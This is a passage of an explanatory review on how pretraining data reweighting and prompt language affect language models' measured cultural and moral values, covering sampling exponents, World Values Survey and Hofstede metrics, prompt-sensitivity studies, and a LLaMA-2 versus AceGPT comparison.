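# Measured effects of pretraining data reweighting on language models' cultural and moral values

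## How training data is weighted and how a model's values are scored

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, which contains far more English than Arabic and far more writing from some countries and decades than from others. Populations also differ in their beliefs about religion, sex, authority and work, so researchers have asked language models survey questions on these subjects and compared the answers with those of national samples. Some researchers also compare models trained on different data mixtures. A data mixture is the set of shares of a model's training text that come from each language, region, source or period. Data reweighting means changing those shares, either by sampling some text more or less often than in proportion to its volume or by adding new text.

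These studies try to separate the training effect from the prompting effect. The training effect is the difference in score between two models trained on different data and asked the same question in the same language. The prompting effect is the difference in score when one model is asked the same question in two languages. Isolating the training effect is difficult because two models rarely differ only in their data mixture, and because "score" can refer to several quantities that respond differently to the same change in answers.

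### Where the mixture enters training

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a huge corpus by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to answer questions. Continued pretraining trains an existing model in the same way on a new corpus. Post-training then uses supervised fine-tuning on example answers to teach the model to follow instructions, and preference or reinforcement learning to teach it to prefer some answers over others.

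In *NileChat*, El Mekki, Atou and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, for one pass over 98.57 billion words. The corpus contained Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, including text that another model had translated or written. It also contained standard Arabic, English, French, mathematics and code, which the team included so that the model would not forget what it already knew. They then fine-tuned two copies on instructions, one for each dialect, and averaged the copies' parameters into a single model. Comparing this model with the original Qwen therefore measures the combined effect of the new corpus, the instruction tuning and the merging.

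A developer can adjust the mixture during pretraining, continued pretraining or post-training. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines a mixture as a list of non-negative weights that add up to one, where each weight is the probability of drawing training text from a given domain. The weights may stay fixed for the whole run (static mixing) or change during it (dynamic mixing). In continued pretraining, the main choice is how much new and old text to combine. In post-training, the developer picks instructions and examples of preferred answers, and less cultural material is available.

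Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a language model to label cultural content in 5.6 million items from public datasets. The model marked such content in 65% of the pretraining documents, 12% of the instruction prompts, 18% of the preference prompts and under 1% of the reasoning prompts. The true gap between pretraining and the later stages is probably smaller. The pretraining sample greatly over-represented small languages, with up to 10,000 documents from each non-English language and 100,000 in English, and the team labelled whole pretraining documents but only users' prompts in the later stages. Agreement on culture between the model and human annotators was also modest in several languages, though the humans did not agree much with one another either.

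### The sampling rule

The simplest policy is to draw text from each language in proportion to its volume. For a language with little text, that comes close to leaving it out. In the corpus behind *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of eleven languages used in South-East Asia, English would have taken 94.3% of the sample. The usual remedy flattens the proportions with an exponent:

share_i = n_i^a / Σ_j n_j^a

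Here n_i is the amount of text available in language i, and a is a number between 0 and 1. Each language's share is proportional to its amount of text when a = 1, and all shares are equal when a = 0. Many papers write the exponent as 1/T and call T the temperature, so a higher temperature makes the shares more equal.

If a developer has 90 billion English tokens and 10 billion Arabic tokens, and samples each language in proportion to its token count raised to the power a, the odds of drawing English rather than Arabic are 9^a to 1.

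| Exponent a | Odds, English to Arabic | Arabic share | Passes over the Arabic text in a 100-billion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 to 1 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.93 to 1 | about 34% | about 3.4 |

The last column matters because reweighting creates no new text. At a = 0.5 the run draws 25 billion Arabic tokens from a stock of 10 billion, so the model trains on each one 2.5 times on average, compared with 0.83 times for each English token.

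*How Robust is Neural Machine Translation to Language Imbalance* (2022) traces the rule to multilingual BERT, an early model covering about a hundred languages, and gives 0.2 to 0.7 as the usual range for the exponent. In the example, an exponent of 0.2 gives Arabic a 39% share, and 0.7 gives it 18%. The values Chen and colleagues collected from published models fall within this range. Multilingual BERT used 0.7, its successors XLM-R and mT5 used 0.3, and the developers of mmBERT lowered the exponent from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.3 during training. *Equity with Efficiency* flattened the distribution less, using a temperature of 1.21 (a of about 0.83), which left English at 89.7% to match its share in Meta's Llama 2.

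The need to repeat text limits how far a small language can be upweighted. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025), a study of continued pretraining, cites earlier work in which the returns from repeated text fell quickly after about four passes, and its own runs stopped at six. *UniMax* (2023) uses a sampling rule that splits the budget as evenly as possible without going through any language's text more than N times. With a cap of four passes and a budget of 100 billion tokens, the Arabic in the example would get 40 billion tokens and the English 60 billion.

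The shares in a data mixture add up to one, so when one language gains, another loses, which complicates the reading of almost any experiment on mixtures. To address this, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the share of English in two ways. In one set of runs they held the total at 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less of everything else. In the other they held the non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added English on top, which lengthened the runs to as much as 225 billion tokens. Prediction in the other languages worsened once English passed roughly 40% in the runs with a fixed total, but held steady up to 60% when English was added on top. If a model's values shift after a developer doubles the Arabic share, the cause may be the extra Arabic, the reduced English, or the longer training.

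Reweighting can also change a model's competence. In the same study, models with three billion parameters all saw 40 billion English tokens, but they scored 5.5 to 7.5 points lower on English benchmarks when the other languages were weighted more evenly than when those languages kept their natural proportions. A model that has become worse at reading multiple-choice questions will also answer a values survey differently, for reasons unrelated to values.

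### The surveys

Most studies take their human answers from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey that began in 1981. For Wave 7, the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German social-science data archive, lists 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that each country contributed more than 1,000 completed questionnaires, and that the survey's organisers translate the questions into every language that at least 15% of a population speaks as a first language. Topics range from trust, migration and corruption to religion, ethics and political regimes. Some of the Wave 7 answers used as targets are now nine years old. An eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned until 2026.

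The Inglehart–Welzel map condenses a small part of this material into two coordinates per country. The vertical axis runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, family ties) to secular-rational ones. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as equality and a say in public decisions. The map uses only ten indicators. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists indicators including the importance of God in one's life, whether abortion and homosexuality are ever justifiable, trust in other people, happiness, and willingness to sign a petition.

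Researchers compute the map's coordinates in different ways. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of answers along which countries differ most, and then rescales the results to match the published map (x = 1.81 × first component + 0.38, y = 1.61 × second component − 0.01). *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) uses equal-weight averages of standardised answers so that the same rule applies to people and models. As a result, distances on the two versions of the map are not interchangeable. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) also interprets the map, describing humanity's drift towards the secular, self-expressive corner as an "emancipatory moral progression", which is a value judgement about the data.

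In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built a broader measure, GlobalOpinionQA, from 2,203 questions in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from WVS Wave 7. The Pew questions lean towards politics, media, technology, religion and ethnicity. The team warned that these surveys were not designed for language models and that national averages hide a great deal of disagreement within each country.

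The oldest of the instruments is the survey module of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) describes it as 24 questions that yield six national scores: power distance, individualism, uncertainty avoidance, masculinity, long-term orientation and indulgence. A formula computes each score from four questions, so changing one answer can shift the whole score. The original respondents were 116,000 IBM employees in 40 countries. *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility*, an analysis of World Values Survey data, reports that Hofstede built the uncertainty avoidance index around a question about how often employees felt nervous or tense at work. It adds that critics have long doubted whether a questionnaire for one company's staff can describe nations.

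### From answers to scores

An alignment score measures how closely a model's survey answers match those of a given human population.

- Exact match is the proportion of cases in which the model picks the same option as a real respondent. If it matches 3 respondents out of 10, it scores 30%.
- Partial credit applies to ordered answers and equals 1 minus the distance between the two answers divided by the number of options minus 1. On a four-point scale, answering 1 where the respondent answered 2 earns 1 − 1/3, or 67%.
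- The share of respondents who chose the model's answer is what its name suggests. If 60% of Moroccans chose the option that the model picked, the model scores 60% on that question.
- A distance between answer distributions compares the whole spread of the model's answers with the whole spread of human ones. If a model says yes 90% of the time and a population 70%, the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) is 0.20.

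In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) scored answers by exact match, which they called "Hard", and with partial credit, which they called "Soft". They had models play 303 Egyptian and 303 American respondents matched on age, sex, class, education and marital status, and excluded every case in which a matched pair had given the same answer. This makes the test better at distinguishing the two countries, but the scores then cover only questions on which the matched respondents differed. El Mekki and colleagues used the share of respondents as their measure.

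Durmus and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon distance to compare a model's answers with a population's. If P is the model's distribution, Q is the population's, and M is their average, the distance is the square root of (½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)). With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The alignment score is 1 minus the distance. For ordered questions, some researchers prefer the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale. On a four-point scale of length 1, moving 20% of answers from one option to the next gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.07, and moving them three steps gives 0.20. Total variation distance ignores the order of the options, so it is 0.20 in both cases.

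The choice of score matters because the scores do not rise and fall together. For example, four hypothetical models might answer a question on which 10% of a population agree strongly, 50% agree, 30% disagree and 10% disagree strongly. Because each model answers once for the whole population, its exact-match score equals the share of respondents who chose its answer.

| Model's behaviour | Exact match / share of respondents | Partial credit | 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance |
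|---|---|---|---|
| Always "agree strongly" | 10% | 53% | 0.13 |
| Always "agree" | 50% | 80% | 0.44 |
| Always "disagree" | 30% | 73% | 0.30 |
| Answers in the population's own proportions | 36% | 72% | 1.00 |

A model that switches from "agree strongly" to "agree" gains 40 points on one measure and 27 on another, so a five-point shift is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used. On the first two measures, a model that always gives the most popular answer scores higher than one whose answers match the population's distribution exactly. Partial credit also gives high scores to answers near the middle of the scale. If respondents are spread evenly across a ten-point scale, a model that knows nothing about the population earns 72% by always answering 5 and 50% by always answering 1.

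### What a shift can mean

Researchers who change a model's training data may find that its answers change, that they move towards the target population's answers, or that they move towards those answers more than towards other populations' answers. Only the last finding supports a claim such as "Arabic text made the model more Egyptian".

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how far a model's answers move and how much closer they get to human answers. Let B be the model's baseline answer, R its answer after the change, H the human distribution and d a distance. Movement is d(R, B). Approach is d(B, H) − d(R, H), which is positive when the gap has narrowed. If 40% of a population answer yes and a model goes from 60% yes to 10%, it has moved by 0.50 in the right direction but overshot, so the gap has grown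 from 0.20 to 0.30. The paper's data on changes of question language contain a milder case, in which the answers of the Chinese model Qwen3-235B moved by 0.128 on average while the gap to the matching populations grew by 0.034.

Approach can still mislead when a study scores only one population. Suppose that extra Arabic text raises a model's score against Egypt from 50 to 55 and its score against the United States from 60 to 68. The model has approached Egypt by five points, but the United States by eight. This can easily happen if the extra training merely teaches the model to give more moderate answers or keep to the answer format, since either may raise its score against nearly every population. Subtracting the United States gain from the Egypt gain corrects for this, and here gives a relative gain of minus three. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) makes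 a similar comparison, tracking agreement with several countries before and after post-training. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) shows why such comparisons are useful, because every model it tested was still closer to the United States when prompted to answer as people from France. Even a positive relative gain has to exceed the noise in survey answers from the wording and order of the options.

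### Language, culture and conduct

Most training mixtures vary by language, while most surveys report results by country. AlKhamissi and colleagues explicitly assume that a language can stand in for its dominant culture, though they concede that Egyptians may post their opinions online in English. Languages and countries match only roughly in the survey's fieldwork. GESIS lists Arabic as the interview language in seven countries, from Morocco to Iraq, and lists seven languages for the Philippines alone. Arora and colleagues reduced the problem by using only 13 languages, each spoken mainly in one country or a fairly narrow region, which excludes Arabic, Spanish and English.

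The same problem affects the training text. An Arabic corpus may consist partly of translated American school material, which, as El Mekki and colleagues point out, often keeps the outlook of its source. Sahu and colleagues found that adding languages to a dataset increased the number of places it covered but did not raise the proportion of cultural content for long. There is also some evidence from the models themselves. *Clash of Languages* (2026) grouped languages by how a model's political neutral point shifted with the language of the prompt, then compared the groups with a standard division of the world into civilisations. The median match over 330 ways of running the analysis was 0.03, on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, so the shifts hardly followed cultural boundaries.

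Stating a population's values is also different from acting on them. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, gave standard value questionnaires to more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and asked them which values should come first in concrete situations such as family disputes. Questionnaire answers only weakly predicted these priorities, which could reverse from one topic to the next. If that holds for people, a model's answer about the importance of obedience is weak evidence of the advice it would give a daughter who wants to move abroad. For this reason, *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* uses behavioural scenarios instead of direct questions, although it then converts the choices back to the survey's answer scales to place each model on the map.

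## How far answers move when only the question changes

A model's survey answers can change without any change to its training. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so two identical requests can produce different answers. Answers also depend on the question's wording, its language, and any country it mentions. A researcher who credits a new data mixture with changing a model's values therefore needs to know how much the same model's answers vary without retraining.

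### Random draws, wording and tone

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five of OpenAI's GPT models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map in English, telling them to answer as an average human being. The models' answers were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The team warned that this result might depend on the language and phrasing of the prompts.

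In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, An Duy Nguyen and Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad measured the effect of phrasing by repeating the procedure on 12 models, from the small Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote 30 versions of the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the question, by combining three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". The neutral tone told the model it was responding to a survey question, the friendly tone invited it to share its honest thoughts, and the tone they called combative told it to answer directly and decisively. They also ran one neutral prompt ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random draws.

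They then computed a noise-to-signal ratio for each pair of model and question:

ratio = (seed spread + prompt spread) / between-model spread

The seed spread is the standard deviation of a model's answers over the ten seeds, and the prompt spread is the standard deviation over the 30 prompts. The between-model spread is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to the same question. For example, Google's Gemma2-2B's ratings of the importance of God, on a scale from 1 to 10, had a seed spread of 1.62 and a prompt spread of 1.52, which add up to 3.14. The between-model spread was 1.90, so the ratio is 3.14 / 1.90, or 1.65.

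Three of the 120 pairs had too few usable answers to score. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the other 117 and exceeded 2 in 14, with a median of 0.87. Models differed enormously:

| Model | Median ratio | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| AceGPT-7B | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |
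| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

GPT-4o's answers were far less stable than those of its smaller version, so a larger model does not necessarily answer more consistently. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are lower bounds, because Anthropic's interface has no seed setting and the model's seed spread was recorded as zero. The question on abortion had the highest median ratio (1.38), and the question on which qualities children should learn had the lowest (0.00).

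The count of 49 is somewhat high because Nguyen and Ahmad add the two spreads together. They call this conservative, but a larger numerator makes it easier for a pair to exceed 1. The usual rule for independent sources of noise is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. Using that rule on their full table leaves roughly 37 of the 117 pairs above 1, or about a third instead of 42%.

Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units on the map, slightly more than the 2.39 units between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the neutral tone. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11 units. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed the models towards the secular, self-expressive corner, so researchers cannot assume that these shifts cancel out.

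Small changes in a question's wording also affected the results. The researchers at first asked about "the role of God", partly because one model did not reliably answer the official question, "How important is God in your life?" The substitute was the noisiest of the ten questions, with a median ratio of 1.45. Restoring the official wording lowered the ratio to 0.95.

A model's answers to a question can still vary when the question's ratio is low. The median ratio for whether homosexuality is justifiable was only 0.57, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer under 25 of the 29 other prompts. These departures are reported as "sign flips", but the term overstates them because it includes moves of one point on the ten-point scale. The standard deviation of Claude's answers was 1.23 points.

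### What the ratio can show

The denominator of the ratio is the spread between 12 models, not between human populations. If a model's answers vary by 1 point on a question where the models' averages differ by 0.8 points and national averages differ by 3, the ratio is 1.25. A single answer then cannot reliably distinguish this model from the others, but it could still distinguish a very religious country from a very secular one. Conversely, four models gave the maximum answer of 10 on homosexuality every time while others answered lower, which produced a large denominator and low ratios whether or not the difference was cultural.

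The between-model spread also mixes differences in size, developer, post-training and data. To detect a training effect, researchers need to compare two models that differ only in their data, and judge the difference in their answers against its uncertainty. Averaging over many prompts reduces this uncertainty. If the 30 prompts are a fair sample of possible wordings, the uncertainty in a model's average answer is its prompt spread divided by the square root of 30. For Gemma2-2B on the importance of God, that is 1.52 / 5.48, or about 0.28 points. Researchers who word each question 30 ways can therefore detect shifts they would miss with one prompt.

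Averaging over many prompts in the same tone does not remove the effect of two models responding differently to that tone. If friendly prompts move one model's answers by two units and the other's hardly at all, a study that uses only friendly prompts will show what looks like a difference in values, however many prompts it includes. Nguyen and Ahmad also point out that a model could give steady answers and pass their test on every question, even if those answers had nothing to do with the attitudes that the survey measures in people.

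### The Arabic model that could not be placed

AceGPT-7B, a Saudi-Chinese model adapted for Arabic, is the model in this study most relevant to training data. Nguyen and Ahmad placed a model on the map only if it answered all ten questions, and AceGPT gave no usable answer on national pride under any of the 30 prompts. When they filled the gap with the midpoint of the scale as an illustration, AceGPT was closest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby.

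The pair take this as evidence against a simple training-data explanation, under which Arabic text should have moved the model towards Arab populations. They add that three Qwen2.5 models, which a Chinese company trained heavily on Chinese text, all fell in the self-expressive half of the map. They attribute the Western position of language models less to the composition of training data than to the instrument, which consists of ten questions asked in English.

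The evidence is too thin for that conclusion. They did not test the model from which AceGPT was adapted, so their data can't show whether Arabic training changed its answers, or in which direction. They also acknowledge that AceGPT might answer differently in Arabic. The label "refusal" is doubtful too, because they applied it to any reply from which their software could not extract an answer. AceGPT gave usable answers on happiness under only 6 of the 30 prompts, and on the importance of God under only 4, which looks more like trouble with the answer format than reluctance to discuss national pride. When they repeated one prompt with ten seeds and more randomness, AceGPT answered the national pride question in five runs. Llama3.1-8B is a clearer case of refusal, since its missing answers under all 30 prompts were confined to homosexuality and abortion.

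Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell had already questioned such measurements in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). According to Nguyen and Ahmad's summary, the study tested five leading models and found three kinds of failure. Measured alignment depended on how the researchers ran the test (a lack of stability), alignment on some issues did not predict alignment on others (a lack of extrapolability), and instructions to represent a particular culture did not work reliably (a lack of steerability). If steerability fails, a model's poor imitation of Egyptians is weak evidence about how much Egyptian text it learned from.

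### Wording matters more than chance

Modern models mostly give the same answer when the prompt stays the same. Bulté and Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, ran every prompt 12 times on ten models, varying only the randomness setting and whether the system prompt was empty or told the model to be a helpful assistant. On average, 87% of the answers to a prompt matched the most common answer, with a range from 76% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to 94% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

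Rewording has a much larger effect, at least when models write freely. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. Each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones on each topic in each language. The team trained a simple classifier on the passages for and against, then used it to score where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. They call the average of these scores the neutral point.

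The ten neutral passages for each combination of model, topic and language came from ten different prompts, and differences among those passages accounted for 88% of the total variance. Hardly any of this was due to chance, since the share only fell from 87.3% to 86.8% when the team reran five models with the randomness turned off. Some prompts asked about different aspects of a topic, such as the cost of renewable energy or its infrastructure, but this explained only 3.8% of the variation within a combination. Most of the rest came from the particular wording, in ways the team could not pin down. They conclude that ten passages are too few to establish one model's position on one topic in one language, although averages over many combinations are reliable.

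### Changing the language

Researchers agree that changing only the prompt can change a model's answers. In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) found that models answered fairly consistently within one language but often differently when asked the same question in another. They also found larger differences between sizes of the same model than between models from different developers. If a small regional model and a large general one give different answers, the gap may therefore come from size rather than data.

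Amayuelas and colleagues found that changing one word in the prompt to a near-synonym, such as "about" to "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.163 on their scale. Changing the language moved it by 0.284, and changing the model by 0.085. Language accounted for about 7.4% of the total variance in the neutral point and model for 1.4%. When variation between prompts was excluded, the shares were 62% for language, 26% for topic and 12% for model.

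Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic, so no language shifted the models' answers in a consistent direction across topics. The models shared much of this pattern, and the average of ten models predicted the eleventh's results by language and topic with a correlation of 0.61. However, all 11 models received the same translated phrases, with only one translation per language, so the shared pattern may come partly from the translation.

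The choice of model had a small effect, but data reweighting could have a larger one. The team did not choose models for their contrasting data mixtures and could not inspect the training data. Large multilingual models from different companies may have learned from similar text.

In the broadest audit of survey answers, Bulté and Terryn translated 24 questions from Hofstede's survey module and 39 from the World Values Survey into 11 languages, with corrections by native speakers, and collected 332,640 responses. They paired each language with one country, such as Arabic with Egypt and Portuguese with Brazil. In one set of prompts, they changed only the language and asked for the perspective of "a human". In a second, they kept to English and named a nationality, and in a third, they changed the language and named a nationality.

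The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures variation across countries. The table gives some of the results for the World Values Survey questions, averaged over the ten models.

| Question | People in the 11 countries | Models, language changed | Models, nationality named in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 39 questions | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
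| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Is abortion justifiable? | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Is suicide justifiable? | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Is it important to know about science in daily life? | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

On average, changing the language moved the models' answers about as much as naming a nationality did, and nearly as much as people's answers differ across the 11 countries. The models' variation resembled people's much less on individual questions. On homosexuality, where people in different countries disagree sharply, the models gave high ratings in nearly every language. On the importance of science, the models' answers varied almost twice as much as people's. The coefficient exaggerates some of these contrasts because the same spread produces a smaller value when the average answer is high.

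Some of the prompting effect comes from translation. The official German version of a question about casual sex refers to intercourse with frequently changing partners, while the Arabic version refers to sex outside marriage. Bulté and Terryn noticed such differences but kept the existing translations.

Language also affects whether a model answers at all. When prompts asked for a human's perspective, GPT-4 gave usable answers to 92% of them in Japanese but only 36% in Persian. When other prompts specified no perspective, it sometimes answered as a person and sometimes as a machine. For example, it rated leisure "very important" in some answers and "not at all important" in others, where it explained that an artificial intelligence needs no leisure. The researchers therefore left the prompts without a perspective out of their main analysis. The same inconsistency could distort a comparison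 of training data, because extra training that only makes a model more willing to answer as a person would look like a change in its values.

### Whether the answers move towards the speakers

Changing the language could make a model answer more like the people who speak it. Bulté and Terryn tested this by correlating the models' scores for the 11 countries with the human scores. The results for four of Hofstede's dimensions, averaged over the ten models, show how little the language contributed:

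| Dimension | Local language only | Local language and nationality | English and nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Masculinity | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

With only 11 countries, a single correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant. The average correlations for language alone are well below that, and even the sign differed between models. On masculinity, for example, the correlation was −0.66 for Mistral Large and 0.64 for Alibaba's Qwen.

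Amayuelas and colleagues also looked for a link with human values by comparing the neutral points with World Values Survey answers, averaged by language, on the 11 topics that the survey covers. No correlation was significant after correcting for the number of topics tested. This is weak evidence that no link exists, as they acknowledge, because with 16 languages even a single uncorrected test needs a correlation of about 0.5 to reach significance. The neutral point is also an odd thing to compare with a survey, because it describes how a model balances two arguments that it wrote itself, and a population's support for a policy need not affect that balance.

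Moral judgments give a more direct test. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) asked 13 openly available models, in six languages, whether actions were permissible. One of its datasets contains dilemmas that native speakers of each language had judged. The models matched those judgments much better in some languages than in others, which we would not expect if they took on the morals of each language's speakers. Their weighted F1, an accuracy-like measure from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

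On a separate set of dilemmas that Chinese annotators had judged, the models did no better in Chinese than in other languages, and they scored highest in Russian, at 0.51. The gaps count against the idea that a prompt in Hindi brings out the moral views of Hindi speakers. They do not prove that the models applied the morals of English speakers in every language, because they could partly reflect weaker comprehension in Arabic and Hindi, or dilemmas that are harder in some languages than in others.

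Farid and colleagues then examined the reasons one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, gave for its judgments. It reasoned mainly from consequences in five of the six languages and mainly from duties in Hindi. The team also searched training data for text that matched the models' responses. Verbatim overlap was only about 3%, although the sources of the matching text differed considerably by language. Similar moral reasoning can evidently accompany different training text, but a search for matching phrases cannot show which text caused a judgment.

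*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026) found that models generally gave more culturally appropriate replies when asked in Arabic than in English. The team collected 1,623 requests for advice and opinions on sensitive subjects in Arab societies. Native Arabic speakers rated six models' replies for cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5, and the team trained a scoring model on these ratings to test further conditions. With the requests in English instead of Arabic, the score fell from 3.92 to 3.26 for Gemini 3.1, from 3.62 to 3.18 for GPT-5, and from 3.86 to 3.34 for Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic speakers. Only Qwen3-30B, the weakest of the six in Arabic, did better in English.

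Several differences may explain why language helped here and not in the surveys. The team chose subjects on which Arab and Western expectations diverge. They also let the models write at length, where religious framing and tone can raise a model's score, and they did not measure agreement with a population's spread of opinion. The English replies were machine-translated into Arabic before scoring, which may have lowered their scores slightly, although a human check found that the translations preserved the relevant content.

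### Naming a country instead

Wedgwood and colleagues compared four ways of asking 101 World Values Survey questions. The first asked each question in the local language without mentioning a country. The other three added a statement that the user came from the country, an instruction to answer as if from there, or a request to predict how someone from there would answer. The table shows how far the model's answers moved away from its answers to the plain question in English, and how far they moved towards the human answers, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

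| Model | Movement, language only | Approach, language only | Approach, user's country stated | Approach, role-play | Approach, prediction | Movement, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 0.261 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.209 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.255 |

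Changing only the language of the question shifted every model's answers by more than 0.10, but brought only Gemini's closer to the speakers' answers, by 0.012. Asking for a prediction reduced the distance from the human answers most for three of the four models. It reduced GPT-5.4's distance by only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini improved slightly more, but gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions.

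These figures provide a baseline for later results. A training effect that brought a model 0.03 closer to a population would be larger than any gain the four models made from a change of language, but no larger than GPT-5.4's gain from a one-line instruction to play a role.

The models did best where countries differ in well-known ways, with the largest gains on religion and for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India. When asked for a prediction, GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States, where its answers without that request needed less correction. It also missed the unusually high trust in institutions that Chinese respondents report. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the models draw on a coarse picture of each country, which helps them predict broad contrasts but not finer ones.

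Bulté and Terryn found some very crude stereotypes in models' answers. Asked about its ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields, and Llama began several answers as a Russian with "Comrade". The study also found that naming a nationality improved agreement with human answers more than changing the language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the nationality in English. Citing earlier research, the paper suggests this may be because models get much of their information about other countries from English text. Whatever the prompt, the models' answers stayed closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

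Asking a model to predict how people in a country would answer a question tests what it knows about that country, whereas asking the question directly tests how it answers by default. More Egyptian text in the training data could improve a model's predictions about Egyptians without changing its default answers. Experiments on training data therefore need to test the two kinds of question separately and keep the system prompt fixed.

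The system prompt can outweigh specialised training. When Altinisik and colleagues added an instruction to respond in keeping with Arab values, Gemini 3.1's score rose from 3.92 to 4.57 and GPT-5's from 3.62 to 4.15, both higher than any of the three Arabic-specialised models scored with the same instruction. A generic instruction to be clear and objective lowered the score of Allam-7B, one of the specialised models, from 3.47 to 2.79. But on questions about vice and prohibited conduct, the cultural instruction lowered GPT-5's score from 3.60 to 3.31, while Fanar 2.0 scored 3.93.

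## Comparisons of existing models with different language mixtures

The easiest way to look for a training effect is to give released models the same survey and compare their answers by the languages in their training text, but these models also differ in many other ways.

### LLaMA-2 and its Arabic-trained descendant

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran an early study that varied both the models' training languages and the language of the questions. They had four models answer 30 World Values Survey questions, in both English and Arabic, as matched Egyptian and American personas. One model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The other three had 13 billion parameters each: LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta trained mainly on English; AceGPT-Chat, which the team describes as LLaMA-2-Chat trained further on Arabic and English; and mT0-XXL, which has a more even mixture of languages. The team worded each question four ways,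 sampled five answers to each wording and kept the most common one.

LLaMA-2-Chat and AceGPT-Chat are the most useful pair to compare because they are the same size and AceGPT is built on LLaMA-2. The table gives their partial-credit scores out of 100. The training effect is AceGPT's score minus LLaMA-2's, and the last column gives the same difference for exact-match scores.

| Survey and language of the question | LLaMA-2-Chat | AceGPT-Chat | Training effect | Training effect, exact match |
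|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, asked in Arabic | 44.67 | 49.49 | +4.8 | +7.3 |
| Egypt, asked in English | 47.95 | 46.15 | −1.8 | +3.2 |
| United States, asked in English | 63.90 | 54.55 | −9.4 | −7.5 |
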